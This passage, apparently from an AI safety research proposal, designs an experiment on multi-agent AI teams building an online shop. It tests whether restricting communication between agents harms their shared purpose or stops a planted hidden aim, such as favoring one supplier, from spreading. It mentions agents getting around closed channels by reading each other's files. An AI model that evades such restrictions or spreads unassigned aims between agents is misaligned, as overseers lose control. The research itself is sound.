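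| Delivery agent | Cut-off with a promise | Cut-off without | Implied value with a promise | Implied value without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the purpose and knows about promises | €3.00 | €0.60 | €60 | €60 |
| Shares the purpose but can't see promises | €1.80 | €1.80 | €36 | €180 |
| Wants only cheap postage | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

A shop whose implied values are too low for some customers and too high for others is missing a connection between its parts, the structural failure that Conway's law predicts. A shop whose implied values are too low for everyone is pursuing a different objective. If closing the channels moved teams only from the top row of the table to the middle row, they would have lost information, but their aims would not have split. If it moved them to the bottom row even when every agent had the full purpose, the case against restricting communication would be much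 stronger than it is now.

The agents must work in separate folders, so that they can't get around a closed channel by reading each other's files. A single agent should also build the whole shop alone, to check that the model can find the right cut-offs. Finally, the experimenters should include some trade-offs that fall entirely within one agent's part. Closing the channels shouldn't affect these, so if they change, something other than the missing messages is responsible.

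The experiment wouldn't have to be large. If the implied value had a standard deviation of €20 across similar teams, then with 50 teams in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be €20 × √(2/50) = €4, so a fall from €60 to €20 would be easy to detect.

The case for restriction would be much harder to test in this way. If agents with open channels adopted an unassigned aim once in 1,000 projects, the 100 teams with open channels would have only about a 10% chance of including even one example. Experimenters could instead plant an aim, for example by privately telling the checkout agent to favor one supplier's goods, and then check whether the catalogue and delivery parts of the shop also came to favor that supplier. If this happened often with open channels and rarely with closed ones, it would show that restriction stops an aim from spreading, but not how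 often agents come up with such an aim by themselves.
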